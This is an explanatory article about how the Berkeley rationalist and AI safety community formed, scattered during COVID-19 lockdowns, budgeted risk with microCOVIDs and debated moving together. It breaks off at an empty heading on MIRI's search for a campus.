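# Pandemic dispersal, remote work and the return to the Bay Area among rationalists and AI safety researchers

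## The Berkeley community before 2020 and what drew people there

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. It grew up online in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and later Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. Many members believe that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and some have made preventing that their job. By 2019, several hundred of them lived in and around Berkeley, California, a university city across the bay from San Francisco. The COVID-19 pandemic scattered them in 2020. From 2021, shared offices, and later the San Francisco AI companies, drew people back.

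Two other groups overlap with the rationalists, and in Berkeley the same people often belonged to all three. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. Its staff use mathematics and computer science to study how to reliably direct future general-purpose AI systems toward known goals. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020 and put its budget at around $6 million. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a 2012 offshoot of MIRI, ran multi-day workshops on how to reason well. A small team maintained the LessWrong website and relied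 on CFAR for much of its administration.

The university had its own group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff, across a Berkeley headquarters and branches at Michigan and Cornell. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, were in San Francisco.

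People and money moved easily among these organizations. Anna Salamon worked for both MIRI and CFAR. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,652,500 over two years to MIRI, with a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the investigator (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). CFAR (2019) counted 66 technical researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at MIRI, CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop. CFAR published the figure while asking for donations. Because the count includes researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, it is better evidence that the researchers belonged to a shared network than that they lived in the same place.

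The clearest description of the overlap between rationalists and effective altruists in Berkeley comes from shortly after this period. In *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, ES and Vaidehi (2022) found the two groups far more mixed there than in any other effective altruist community, and attributed this to the city's concentration of technical AI safety organisations.

### What makes a city a hub

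A hub is a city where enough of a community's members and organisations are based that others move there to be near them. People also move to a city for a job, but that reason for staying ends when the job does. The LessWrong organiser who writes as Vaniver, for example, moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to work for MIRI. By late 2020 he had left MIRI, but he was doing research that he said the concentration of people in the Bay made possible. He wrote that if MIRI moved away, he might not follow for a year or two.

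A hub is also looser than a circle of friends, whose members already know one another. The LessWrong user mingyuan, then on MIRI's staff, helped map who knew whom in the Bay Area, socially or through work, several times. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (mingyuan, 2020) reports that the result was always a connected graph, meaning that a chain of acquaintances linked any two people on it. Most pairs in such a network may never have spoken, but strangers and organisations could still move to Berkeley because of it.

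Several organisations moved to the Bay Area. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the region, GiveWell completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours arrived in 2016. A commenter on the guide by ES and Vaidehi pointed out that only one of the organisations usually credited with founding the hub, CFAR, began in the Bay. The commenter said MIRI and GiveWell had moved there to be closer to their funders, and proposed the name "funders' effects" instead of founders' effects. Each new arrival then gave the next person another reason to come. Berkeley remained a hub even after 80,000 Hours left for Britain in 2019.

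### How many people lived there

No one kept a membership list, but the usual estimate of the community's size is roughly 400 people, based on a footnote in which mingyuan counted group houses. These are homes shared by unrelated adults who chose to live together, and they often host a community's social life. Before the pandemic closed or emptied most of them, there were about 30 in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. At five people per house, they had 190 residents. If half the community lived in group houses, the total was 380.

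mingyuan wrote "at least 400" and thought even that was probably low, because the organisers had sold nearly 300 tickets for the 2019 Winter Solstice, the community's midwinter gathering. Meetups and parties open to anyone usually brought about 150 people, and not the same 150 each time.

This figure is still rough, and the evidence supports little more precision than "a few hundred". Both the average of five people per house and the share of one half are guesses. Four people per house would give a total of about 300, and six would give about 460. If only 40% of members lived in group houses, with five people in each, the total would be 475. The count also leaves out houses elsewhere in the region, such as in Oakland. Ticket sales are an imperfect check, since some buyers travel (Vaniver used to fly to Solstices from Texas) and some residents stay at home. In *The rationalist community's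 location problem* (2020), six weeks before giving the higher figure, mingyuan had put the community at about 300.

### The sources of the pull

People gave many reasons for living in Berkeley, and the reasons depend on physical presence to very different degrees.

The simplest reason to move was a job. Vaniver said he would not have moved except to work at an organisation like MIRI. But a research job requires being there in person only to the extent that the employer or the team wants it. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer, had joined MIRI by the end of 2018 but moved to Berkeley only in 2019, to work more closely with his colleagues. MIRI reported that having him around helped its engineering projects. The Bay's ordinary technology jobs also made it less risky to move there to work for a small nonprofit. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quotes, observed that a programmer there could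 leave one job and find another without also having to find a new city and new friends.

Recruitment required people to meet in person, but only for a few days. MIRI drew most of its hires and trial employees from AI Risk for Computer Scientists, four-and-a-half-day workshops that it ran with CFAR. CFAR reported that by the end of 2019, 12 graduates of these workshops had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that the workshop appeared to have played a real part in nine of those cases. The recruitment did not have to happen in Berkeley. CFAR held 23% of its workshop days in 2018 and 2019 in Europe, and most of the European programmes were in the Czech Republic.

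Location may matter more for getting a recruit to accept an offer. Scott Alexander, in a comment on the first of mingyuan's posts, argued that MIRI could lure a top programmer to the Bay more easily than to Montevideo, Blackpool or even Phoenix, and that an occasional LessWrong reader was more likely to live near Berkeley than near any alternative. Vaniver agreed that concentration helps people get work done, but thought recruitment would benefit from healthy groups near every major university and technology centre, and a single hub draws members away from those groups.

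A dense cluster of employers also made it easy to change jobs within the field. Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding of LessWrong, and mingyuan had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, and mingyuan thought this was possible only because of the critical mass of people in the area. That claim may be too strong. Vaniver guessed that if the organisations had been in different cities, people would still have switched between them, moving when they did. Living nearby makes switching easier, but an employer who accepts remote staff can make it easier too.

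Chance meetings require people to be in the same place, though occasional travel can lead to some. CFAR held reunions for its workshop alumni, and 83 came to a European one in 2018. People who live in the same city meet by chance more often and can follow up the same week.

Friendship and dating depend on physical presence more than Berkeley's other attractions do, because they fill ordinary evenings. mingyuan treated them as part of the community's purpose as well as a private good, arguing that people with stable relationships work better. Moving to Berkeley did not guarantee either one. LessWrong's wiki entry collects complaints from the late 2010s. One describes a Bay Area Solstice whose theme was that newcomers kept arriving on a promise of community and finding a few well-connected people whose time everybody wanted. Much of the social life took place in private homes, where newcomers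 needed an invitation.

Finally, Silicon Valley gave the community access to people from outside it. Technology firms and the university brought a steady flow of able young people to the area, whether or not they had heard of LessWrong, and mingyuan valued the region's ambition and intellectual curiosity. To benefit, the community had to be near where these people arrived, but its members did not need to see one another every day. An organisation in San Jose would have benefited about as much as one in Berkeley.

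### LessWrong 2.0 as a test case

The argument for chance meetings rests largely on one example, the revival of LessWrong. The site had declined since about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to writing fiction and Alexander started his own blog. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, activity was a fraction of its earlier level. LessWrong 2.0 opened to the public in September 2017 with a dedicated team, and activity recovered. Habryka did most of the work. He told mingyuan that he would very probably never have started if he had not known Vaniver socially, and both men had first come to the Bay because MIRI and CFAR were there.

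Vaniver complicated this account in a reply to mingyuan, noting that he had laid the groundwork for the revival while living in Austin, Texas. He suspected that distance had helped, because without a stream of local events to attend, he kept caring about the website instead of becoming indifferent to its decline. He still met other members in person, flying to CFAR reunions and Solstices.

Vaniver's work on the project from Austin fell short. In his launch announcement, *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Vaniver (2017) wrote that he had taken on the project two years earlier but lacked some of the core skills and never had time to make it his top priority. The project progressed once Habryka joined in 2017. Vaniver later recalled that Habryka decided to work on it at a New Year's house party, a couple of months after Vaniver moved to the Bay.

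So the idea and the persistence to keep it alive did not depend on Berkeley, but the person who would make it his main work seems to have been found there, at the kind of event that hubs hold often. Once the two were working together, being in the same city as the other people with a stake in the site made meetings easy to arrange. Vaniver was unsure how much that mattered. He thought it was harder to stay on people's minds without running into them, but he and Habryka had arranged most of their meetings with Yudkowsky without running into him first, and video calls might have worked instead.

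This story is only modest support for the hub, because it is a single success recalled by people who took part. mingyuan believed there were other such stories but felt confident telling only this one. Habryka went much further, saying that the rationalist community as a whole would basically not exist without Berkeley. mingyuan was not sure, and could imagine stronger local groups without it, like the early one in New York. Vaniver expected that communities would have formed in New York, Boston, Seattle and the Bay Area even if MIRI had always been in Oxford.

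### What it cost to live there

Rent was the main complaint. On Ward Street in Berkeley, where members were trying to settle close together, a house with three bedrooms and one bathroom cost $4,100 a month in 2017, according to a notice reproduced in LessWrong's wiki entry. Sharing lowered the rent. One commenter on mingyuan's first post had lived in North Oakland for six years, in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in only one of them. Alexander defended the Bay as a base for the community's work but called it a terrible place to live in many ways. He named crime, wildfires, blackouts, taxes and housing, which by the index he used cost five times as much in Berkeley as in Phoenix. mingyuan worried that the fire season was growing longer each year. People had been telling the Berkeley rationalists to move somewhere better for about as long as the community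 had existed, but had never agreed on where.

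## Lockdown and departures from Berkeley, 2020–2021

In mid-March 2020, Bay Area counties ordered residents to stay at home. Over the following months, most of the Berkeley community seems to have moved away, some back to their families and others to the countryside or a cheaper city. Such movement away from a hub is called dispersal. People who disperse may still belong to the community and do the same work.

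### Leaving the city, the house or the community

In 2020 and 2021, some members left Berkeley, some left a shared house and some left the community, in each case without doing the other two.

In *reflections on lockdown, two years out* (2023), mingyuan recalled that everyone who worked at MIRI had left Berkeley. The staff kept working for the institute, and some of its researchers lived in small groups in the countryside.

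Other people moved out of large houses but stayed in Berkeley. Large households were hard to run under lockdown because so many residents had to agree on precautions, and one member recalled that lots of people had regrouped into smaller ones. Some large houses may therefore have closed without any of their residents leaving the city.

Leaving the community is harder to observe, since people don't have to announce it. One member wrote in 2021 that they had recently left the Bay community, partly because of pressure to be extremely careful about the virus. Another, who was still living in Berkeley when commenting on *The rationalist community’s location problem*, had found during the pandemic that a partner, a dog and some new hobbies were enough. This person still wanted to belong to a close-knit community but no longer minded whether it was a rationalist one.

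### Why it became easy to leave

Before the pandemic, mingyuan had dismissed every suggestion that the community leave Berkeley. Several hundred people had jobs, leases, schools, organisations and friends there, and getting them all to move looked too hard. Lockdown weakened most of these ties within a few weeks.

During lockdown, people in Berkeley could no longer have dinner with friends who lived a few streets away, and video calls worked just as well from another state. They still had to pay rent. A commenter on mingyuan's post put the cost of housing in a Berkeley group house at about $12,000 a year. That was cheap for the area, but residents had mostly been paying to be around their friends.

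Work and classes then went remote, so members could keep their jobs or finish their degrees from somewhere else. Leases still tied renters to Berkeley, but mingyuan pointed out in September 2020 that people could terminate expensive ones. Renters who worked remotely and couldn't see their friends had little reason to keep paying Berkeley prices, though homeowners were less free to leave.

Each departure also made staying less attractive, since it left people with fewer friends nearby. mingyuan thought that most of those who remained stayed because their friends were there, they hoped the others would come back, and they had no better place in mind.

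Empty rooms could also raise the rent for the residents who stayed. mingyuan's house had eight rooms, and both before and after the pandemic far more people wanted to live there than it could hold. During lockdown it had only three residents for a time, and they considered giving up more than once. If rent were $1,000 a room, three people covering the full $8,000 a month would each pay almost $2,700. That rent is hypothetical, and a landlord or a friend may have helped, but the example suggests how a house could close even though some of its residents wanted to stay.

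### Two households in Nevada

An independent researcher who had moved from the Bay Area to Las Vegas about three months earlier explained why in a comment on mingyuan's September post. His girlfriend needed to stay in the United States, and both of them wanted lower costs. Las Vegas was the closest city to the Bay with roughly normal American housing prices. Their new apartment had 50% more space at about half the rent. The move cost around $300.

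The saving meant that in Las Vegas he did not have to think about money within a year, as he would have had to in the Bay. He said that this let him explore very different research directions. He continued his research after the move and still discussed it on LessWrong.

He also said there was a decent chance he would have gone to Phoenix or Salt Lake City instead if either had had a cluster of rationalists. Another commenter, who had lived in Las Vegas for about four years, had tried to start a LessWrong meetup there, but nobody ever came.

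The second household was in Reno, where two AI safety researchers shared a house and advertised a spare room at $400 a month. A bus to the Bay Area cost about $20 and took around eight hours. The researchers hoped to fill the house with others in their field, with more than three people in its three bedrooms if necessary, and then to open a second house nearby. They described themselves as not very social. They talked over Discord, a chat service, and sometimes went hiking or gave each other whiteboard talks on mathematics and machine learning.

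Reno is weaker evidence of dispersal than Las Vegas, because at least one of the two researchers there seems to have lived in the city already. In their advertisement, they mention a small meetup they had kept going before the pandemic. The pandemic gave them a larger pool of possible housemates who were free to live anywhere. But cheap rent and two colleagues had not drawn a third researcher by September 2021, when the room was still available. The pair admitted that they had not tried very hard to fill it, so the vacancy is only weak evidence about demand.

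### Living under house agreements

In the group houses that stayed open, each resident's choices now affected everyone else's health. Someone who went on a date without consulting their housemates might bring the virus home to eight people. Houses therefore wrote agreements about what residents could do, and they borrowed rules from one another. One house adapted its protocol from a shared house called Dreamship, whose residents had started from the rules of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

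A common arrangement let housemates meet others outdoors with masks and distancing, but required the whole group to decide on everything else. One of the people behind microCOVID, a project that estimated the risk of everyday activities, lived under rules like this until the summer of 2020 and later described them on the project's blog. Housemates had to decide whether three hours outdoors without masks was riskier than half an hour indoors with them. They also had to weigh one person's wish to see a partner against another's wish to see a massage therapist or similar practitioner, though each visit would benefit only one of them and put both at risk.

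This kind of bargaining quickly gets harder as a house grows. Two people have one relationship to manage, five people have ten, and nine people have 36. If everyone also has a veto, the most cautious resident sets the rules. A member who lived only with a spouse described settling whether to go on bike rides in a single conversation, after about a month indoors. A resident of a house of about five found the talks annoying but manageable, and thought the company was worth it. In larger houses, people who were already worn out sometimes stopped trying to renegotiate, so the strictest rules stayed in place.

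People outside the movement had the same troubles. The Bold Italic, a San Francisco magazine, described Kaleidoscope, an eight-person co-op that Lydia Laurenson, one of its members, called "tech hippie". Its residents made decisions by consensus, wrote 13 pages of guidelines that other co-ops copied and revised, and adjusted rent shares to what each person could afford when new costs came up. Laurenson thought shared homes without such habits might find decisions harder.

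A former resident of one Bay Area house said that conflict arose there because people could not leave the house for months and had no relief from ordinary disagreements. Negotiations over Covid precautions had not been a major cause, according to the resident.

### A year indoors

mingyuan's household went further than most, and in March 2021 she published an account of a full year of strict lockdown. It had started with about ten people, among them couples, close friends and fairly new arrivals, and several left or joined during the year. The household and its few outside contacts came to about 12 people. Day to day they saw one another, worked and sometimes went for walks. Most of her housemates had travelled at some point, a few of them abroad, and mingyuan had gone out least. Others in her circle were stricter still. One person moved to a cabin and saw nobody except a partner.

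She had never decided to do this for a year. She kept asking herself whether she could manage another month or two, and the end kept moving later. Two households could in principle merge, but if each had ten members, a hug between two friends concerned all twenty people. She found that living with so many housemates made it seem unnecessary to look for other company. She did not adjust when this stopped being true, and had not even been video-calling her friends.

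Other members said they were cautious because of what their friends would think. One said he had worried less about the disease than about becoming someone his careful friends would not meet. He therefore avoided people who took risks, and saw that this put the same pressure on them. A group can stay this cautious even if most of its members would privately prefer looser rules, because the first to relax would see less of their friends.

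Several commenters thought the houses' rules had been far too strict for a community of mostly young, healthy people. Others defended at least the early caution, because in February and March 2020 nobody could rule out that the true death rate for young adults was much higher than reported. Some members were still worried about long COVID a year later. The strongest criticism is that many people had settled into a routine by late 2020 and did not revise it, even though much more was known by then about how the virus spread. One member thought the houses should have set a date in advance for reconsidering their rules, though he expected this would have helped only a little.

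It is hard to know how typical such strictness was. The people who joined the discussion of a year in lockdown probably had strong feelings about it. One participant, who avoided socialising indoors but had taken several holidays, suspected that the most cautious members were also the most vocal. When a reader asked in 2023 whether it had been worth it, mingyuan replied that lockdown absolutely had not been, but staying in Berkeley probably had.

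### The microCOVID budget

The microCOVID project tried to replace these negotiations with calculations of risk. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. According to microCOVID's *White Paper » Section 2*, the work began among people in their thirties who shared a nine-person house in San Francisco. Households of effective altruists elsewhere were separately spending hours on the same research, and the San Francisco group soon began informally advising other houses. It released its calculator to the public in August 2020.

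Each activity has an estimated risk in microCOVIDs, and small risks can be added together. A household first agrees on how much risk each resident will accept. The standard option in microCOVID's *White Paper » Section 12* is a 1% chance of infection per year, which is 10,000 microCOVIDs, or about 192 a week. For people who are more vulnerable, or in close contact with someone who is, the paper suggests a tenth of that, or 19 a week.

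A person who lives alone can spend all 192 on outside activities. Someone in a group house cannot, because housemates bring risk home as well. microCOVID's *Risk Tracker*, a spreadsheet for households, assumes that an infected resident has a 30% chance of infecting each housemate. If every resident takes on the same outside risk, a resident of a house of N people faces that risk once directly, plus 30% of it from each of the other N − 1. To keep the total within a limit R, each person's outside budget has to be:

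R ÷ (1 + 0.3 × (N − 1))

For seven people and a limit of 10,000 a year, this gives 10,000 ÷ 2.8, or 3,571 a year, which is 68 a week. The project's blogger lived in a house of seven that adopted exactly this budget. The white paper also has a sample week, with made-up costs for each activity, and together they show how one of those seven housemates could have planned a week:

| One housemate's week | microCOVIDs |
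|---|---|
| Budget | 68 |
| Two trips to the grocery store, at 25 each | 50 |
| Two masked outdoor walks with friends, at 1 each | 2 |
| Left over | 16 |

The remaining 16 would cover many more walks but not a third trip to the store. If all seven residents used their full 68, each would face a total of about 190, with 68 from their own activities and about 122 from the other six. Nearly two thirds of each resident's risk would come from other people's choices, which helps explain why housemates had taken such an interest in one another's plans.

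The budget depends heavily on the 30% figure, which the project justified by saying that people tend to isolate within their homes once they have symptoms. If one infection had been certain to spread to the whole house, the same limit would have allowed only 27 microCOVIDs per person per week, and the two grocery trips would have gone well over that. Even at 30%, a seven-person house on the more cautious limit would have had about 7 each per week, so one trip to the store would have used more than three weeks' allowance.

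The main benefit was that residents no longer needed permission. Housemates agreed once on a limit, and each could then use the allowance for whatever mattered most to them. The blogger reported that stress about COVID in the house fell dramatically. This account covers a single household, and the blogger was helping to build the tool and announcing a new version of it.

The spreadsheet did not cover every situation. Longreads, summarising Gregory Barber's Wired article about the San Francisco housemates, noted that a first date required a special estimate. The housemates wanted to know how often the person shopped and whom they lived with. At least one other group house went further and charged residents for the microCOVIDs they brought home.

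The system also needed honest and regular records. mingyuan described friends who sent over their spreadsheet while admitting that they had not kept it up to date, and her own housemates had not reported reliably either. Without such records, two households that wanted to meet again had to decide how far they trusted each other.

### How many people left

Nobody seems to have counted. The evidence consists of a few members' impressions, written at different times, and one attendance figure.

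In September 2020, mingyuan wrote that most of the rationalist houses she knew had moved or dissolved and that their former residents were spread around the world, though "a fair number" of people had stayed. Her 2023 account was much bleaker, saying that the Berkeley community had died and stayed dead for more than a year. She wrote that three quarters of the group houses had closed in 2020 and never reopened, and that of the hundreds of rationalists who had lived in Berkeley, "probably less than 25%" had stayed through lockdown. She also wrote that REACH, the community's meeting space, was gone and that CFAR had all but stopped existing.

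If three quarters of the approximately 30 group houses she had earlier counted in Berkeley closed, seven or eight would have been left. A quarter of the about 400 members in the whole Bay Area would be roughly 100 people, and the number in Berkeley alone would have been smaller.

In a comment on mingyuan's November 2020 post *Location Discussion Takeaways*, Vaniver said he thought the in-person community had mostly survived quarantine and people's temporary absences, though others might have a different sense of this. He gave better than even odds that MIRI would stay and more than three quarters of the Bay Area's members would remain there or come back.

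mingyuan and Vaniver disagreed partly about what counts as survival. mingyuan counted open houses and people living in Berkeley. Vaniver asked whether the group still held together well enough to resume, and he treated many absences as temporary. Someone who gave up a room in April 2020 but stayed in touch with friends and planned to return would count as a loss for mingyuan but not for Vaniver. Their figures are also compatible, because her one quarter covers those who stayed during lockdown, while his forecast of three quarters also includes those who would return.

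mingyuan and Vaniver disagreed about how much was left to return to. mingyuan wrote that the later community was built around almost entirely different places, institutions and central figures, and that it had not been certain to re-form. Her account deserves more weight on this point because she wrote it knowing the outcome, while Vaniver was guessing eight months into the pandemic. Her percentages deserve less weight because they are rough recollections from about two years after the lockdown, by someone who had stayed to help rebuild and who remembered walking for an hour after dark in early 2021 without meeting anyone.

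Some of the closures would have happened even without the virus. Group houses in the Bay often break up amicably, because young single people change jobs and partners. New houses normally open as old ones close, but in 2020 there were few newcomers to fill them.

The only attendance figure comes from after the worst of the lockdown. About 125 people came to a meetup in Berkeley in late August 2021, compared with the usual 150 before the pandemic, according to *Open Thread 187* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog Scott Alexander started after Slate Star Codex. The meetup was part of a worldwide series for Alexander's readers, many of whom probably came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and had never lived in a group house. The turnout therefore shows that plenty of people within reach of Berkeley wanted to meet again, but not how many of them had been there in 2019.

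Many of the rationalists' neighbours were also thinking of leaving. KQED's *Even as Rents Fall, Some Bay Area Residents Consider Leaving*, a 2020 programme on San Francisco's public radio station, reported that rents had fallen across much of the region since the start of the pandemic. It cited a survey by Fast, an e-commerce company, in which 43% of Californians who could work from anywhere were thinking of leaving the state. The survey measured intentions, and many of those people presumably stayed. If mingyuan's estimate is roughly right, the share of rationalists who left Berkeley was higher than the share of remote workers who considered leaving California, although some of the rationalists probably moved only a short distance. Most of the rationalists were young renters who had lived in Berkeley mainly to be near one another.

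## Why the community did not move somewhere else together

Most people who left Berkeley in 2020 chose a destination alone or with their household. A coordinated move would have required many people and organisations to agree to move to the same place at about the same time. Members began debating one in September 2020, and MIRI looked for a new home of its own until June 2021, but neither the community nor MIRI moved.

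mingyuan opened the debate with *The rationalist community’s location problem*. Her reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some other place would suit the community better than Berkeley.
2. The community had stayed because several hundred people could not coordinate a departure.
3. The pandemic had made coordination much easier.
4. So if the community was ever going to move, this was the time.

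She left the destination blank, called it "Location X" and invited readers to argue for one.

### Whether a better place existed

People suggested many places. mingyuan's list of the usual suggestions included New York, Prague, a castle, a private island and wherever the speaker was from. Readers added Berlin, Bucharest, Madison, Ann Arbor and Oulu in northern Finland. She started a public spreadsheet of nearly 1,500 cells to compare the places and asked others to help fill it in.

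This enthusiasm supports the first premise less than it seems to. Nearly everyone could name somewhere they would rather live, but the argument works only if most members prefer the same place to Berkeley. Suppose three friends live in Berkeley. Their first choices are Boston, Phoenix and Prague, and all of them rank Berkeley second. A proposal to move together to any one of those cities would lose by two votes to one.

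Some members wanted cheap housing and others wanted high salaries, but few places offer both. A resident of Berlin pointed out that rents there were about two thirds lower than in New York. Another commenter replied that most of the software engineers he knew would earn around 70% less in Berlin. Because they already lived cheaply in group houses, lower rent would save them little, and he estimated that their discretionary income would fall by about 75%. People who did not work in software could still have been better off financially in Berlin.

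A place could also suit each household and still be bad for the community. Oliver Habryka and a few others drove to look at Moraga, a quiet suburb near Berkeley. They found it clean and pleasant, but the houses had only about two bedrooms each and stood roughly five times as far apart as in Berkeley. There were no sidewalks and no obvious place to meet. One of Habryka's housemates concluded that people there would hardly see one another unless everyone had a car and made a constant effort.

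Scott Alexander thought the answer depended on the community's purpose. He had no doubt that members should live somewhere else if the aim was to make existing members happy, but for spreading ideas and getting things done, he could hardly imagine a rival to the Bay Area, except perhaps Austin. mingyuan ended up close to this position. In November she wrote that she probably disliked the Bay more than the average member, and that she would probably move everyone to Oxford if she could do it by magic.

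### Assurance contracts

Even if everyone had agreed on Oxford, each member would still have had a reason to wait for the others to go first, because moving there would have been worth little to anyone whose friends stayed in Berkeley. If everyone had waited, nobody would have moved, even though they would all have been better off going together.

An assurance contract is meant to let people commit early to a move without the risk of arriving in a new city alone. Each signer promises to move only if a set number of people sign. If the number is 50 and only 49 sign, nobody has to move.

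Alexander proposed such a contract for the rationalists. He would first have asked MIRI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism whether they would move. If they refused, members would have to decide whether it was worth leaving without them. Those who still wanted to go would set up an organisation, vote on a location and circulate a contract. He suggested a threshold of perhaps 50 signatures.

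Alexander's model was the Free State Project, a campaign to gather libertarians in one American state. By his account, its members studied the options, voted for New Hampshire and promised to move once 20,000 people had signed. They reached that number and moved. He wrote as though all 20,000 had gone, but he gave no count of arrivals, and people could break the promise without penalty.

The proposal dealt with the fear of going first, but it left the choice of city to a vote, and people on the losing side could decline to sign. Fifty people, about an eighth of a community of 400, might be enough to start a second hub, but the first would still be in Berkeley, along with most of the jobs. Another commenter noted that some employers, such as CHAI, could not leave because they were closely tied to larger institutions. Alexander thought that separating members who wanted a pleasant life from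 those working for the organisations might do more harm than good. He also said he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part.

One reader was already trying something similar in Niobrara County, Wyoming, which has about 2,000 residents. He had found 2,200 acres for sale at $1 million, promised $100,000 of his own if enough people were interested, and set up a spreadsheet for names. Another reader worked out that someone in Wyoming with an unusual hobby might have to drive almost four hours to Denver to pursue it.

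The most sceptical reply called coordination "basically impossible" because people needed incompatible things from where they lived. Its author favoured plans that made sense even if nobody else joined and could be copied later. For example, someone might buy a house in a small town within commuting distance of Berkeley, and friends might buy the neighbouring houses as they came up for sale. The first buyer would not need a contract, because the house would be worth having anyway. This approach could gather friends on one street, but it was unlikely to move several hundred people and their employers.

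The second premise was only partly right. Coordination was an obstacle, but members also disagreed about where to go, and an assurance contract helps only when people want the same thing but are afraid to go first.

### What the pandemic made easier

The pandemic plainly lowered the cost of leaving, but it did much less to help members agree on a destination.

The pandemic loosened people's ties to Berkeley, but in some ways it made agreeing on a new location harder. People who had left were settling elsewhere, with new leases and sometimes family nearby. One couple still in Berkeley were considering Columbus and Louisville, mainly to be near relatives. One of them explained that grandparents provide a lot of free childcare, and that a rationalist hub would have to offer something similar to compete. Some people also concluded from the pandemic that they could do without a hub. Another reader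 thought the community did not need a single physical centre, and preferred many places with strong links between them.

A more modest kind of coordination might have worked. One commenter observed that a few people move away every year. If nine people split evenly among Boston, Toronto and New Hampshire, none of those places gains much, but all nine might choose the same city if everyone knew it was the usual alternative to the Bay. This would require only a widely known default, not a contract or a fixed date. It could have influenced someone like the researcher who had moved to Las Vegas. But by then people had argued for so many cities that one reader, who went on to describe the advantages of Madison, saw little value in adding another pitch.

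### Ease of following

Six weeks after her first post, mingyuan recommended staying. *Location Discussion Takeaways* explains that two discussions were running in parallel, one among rationalists in general and one inside MIRI, whose staff also had to try new working arrangements in 2020. MIRI was then mainly considering the Toronto area and a part of rural New Hampshire within a couple of hours' drive of Boston.

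mingyuan worked for MIRI but disagreed with many of her colleagues about this. She thought they were giving too little weight to what would happen to everyone else. Her test for a new location was its ease of following, meaning how readily other members could move there if one organisation went first. She and her housemates went through a list of all the rationalists they knew and asked who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. They could think of five.

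This was one household's guess about other people's plans, and it might have been too low. But even if the household had missed nine out of ten likely followers, the total would have been 50 out of about 400 people. MIRI would also have had trouble leaving without CFAR and LessWrong, because the three organisations were closely linked. mingyuan thought it would clearly be a mistake for CFAR and LessWrong to move away from the centre of the community they worked to build.

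Members can follow a move more easily if the destination is large. A big city can offer a member a software job, work for a partner in another profession, and other people who share an unusual hobby, while the countryside may offer only MIRI. A reader of mingyuan's first post had argued that newcomers to a small town taken over by rationalists would have nobody else to befriend, so they would have to join completely or leave. In a city, they could drift in and out as they discovered whether the group suited them. mingyuan concluded that the community needed either a college town or a major metropolitan area.

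Her first choice was therefore the Bay Area, where MIRI staff who wanted quiet could live in a suburb such as Moraga and still be within reach of everyone else. If the community had to leave California but not the United States, she recommended Boston and neighbouring Cambridge. If it had to leave the country, she recommended Oxford, which already had a group of researchers studying risks to humanity's survival and was an hour by train from London.

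Her main argument for staying was that a failed move could destroy the community. She was less sure than Habryka that everything depended on Berkeley, but she thought the in-person community might well end if the hub did. One reader who agreed with her estimated that even a successful move would set the community back by about five years. Vaniver worried more that if life in the Bay kept getting worse, the community might regret missing its best chance to leave and find a later move harder to organise.

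Later that November, in *How to get the benefits of moving without moving (babble)*, mingyuan picked out three of the reasons people had given for wanting to leave: political stability, nicer surroundings, and the chance to stop stagnating and become a new person. She listed 50 deliberately unpolished ideas for achieving each without leaving the Bay. The last reason helps explain why the debate attracted a lot of interest but few commitments, since someone who mostly wants a fresh start can get one in any new city without the rest of the community.

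### One hub or several

Some members thought the community did not need to replace Berkeley. If nobody could agree on a replacement, it could encourage a second hub and leave the first alone. One reader of mingyuan's September post pointed out that this would require only enough people in one other place, not a consensus or even a plurality. The new hub could also be chosen to suit people whom Berkeley served badly.

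*One hub, or many?*, a question posted on LessWrong in October 2020, asked whether concentrating people in the Bay for years had been good for the community overall. The poster had long heard that other groups lost their best people to Berkeley and then shrank or disappeared. A commenter on mingyuan's post said this had happened in New York and Melbourne, where Berkeley repeatedly recruited core members.

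One reader argued that the choice between one hub and many depended on the goal. The reader thought people who wanted most of their friends to be rationalists should gather in one place, while those who wanted to spread good reasoning or find new uses for it should live in many places and meet different kinds of people. The reader took spreading ideas to be the community's stated aim, and so favoured many hubs. Others disagreed about the aim, and one wrote that developing new methods of thinking required people to sit down together and do hard work, which was easier in one place.

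One commenter also argued that having several hubs would be safer. If almost everyone lives in one city, a single harmful idea, bad social norm or hostile local government can affect the whole community. Many able people will also never move to the Bay, because they cannot get a visa or do not want to live there. The commenter suggested thinking about how to distribute people across a network of cities. Members, including those from the Bay, could spend six months or a year in another hub and bring back friendships and habits.

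The main objection was that the community might be too small. A second hub needs enough people for parties, jobs and dating, and one commenter doubted that the rationalists had ever been numerous or committed enough to sustain several hubs. Another replied that New York and Melbourne had plenty of people until the Berkeley community recruited them. If so, the difficulty was keeping people, and a hub in a new city would have had the same problem.

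mingyuan came to think that several hubs were probably the right answer, insofar as there was one. She suggested building up places that already had a group, such as Prague, London, Oxford and Blackpool, where a hostel known as the EA Hotel housed people working on effective altruist projects. But she admitted that she had no concrete plans for doing so.

*Where would we set up the next EA hubs?* returned to the question in March 2022. It pointed to the many people who had suddenly gone to live in the Bahamas for a time, and took this as a sign that effective altruists would readily move if the result justified it. This is some evidence against the view that members were too settled to move. However, the stay was temporary, so people could keep a home elsewhere, and the post did not consider the Bahamas a good long-term hub.

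### MIRI's search for a campus

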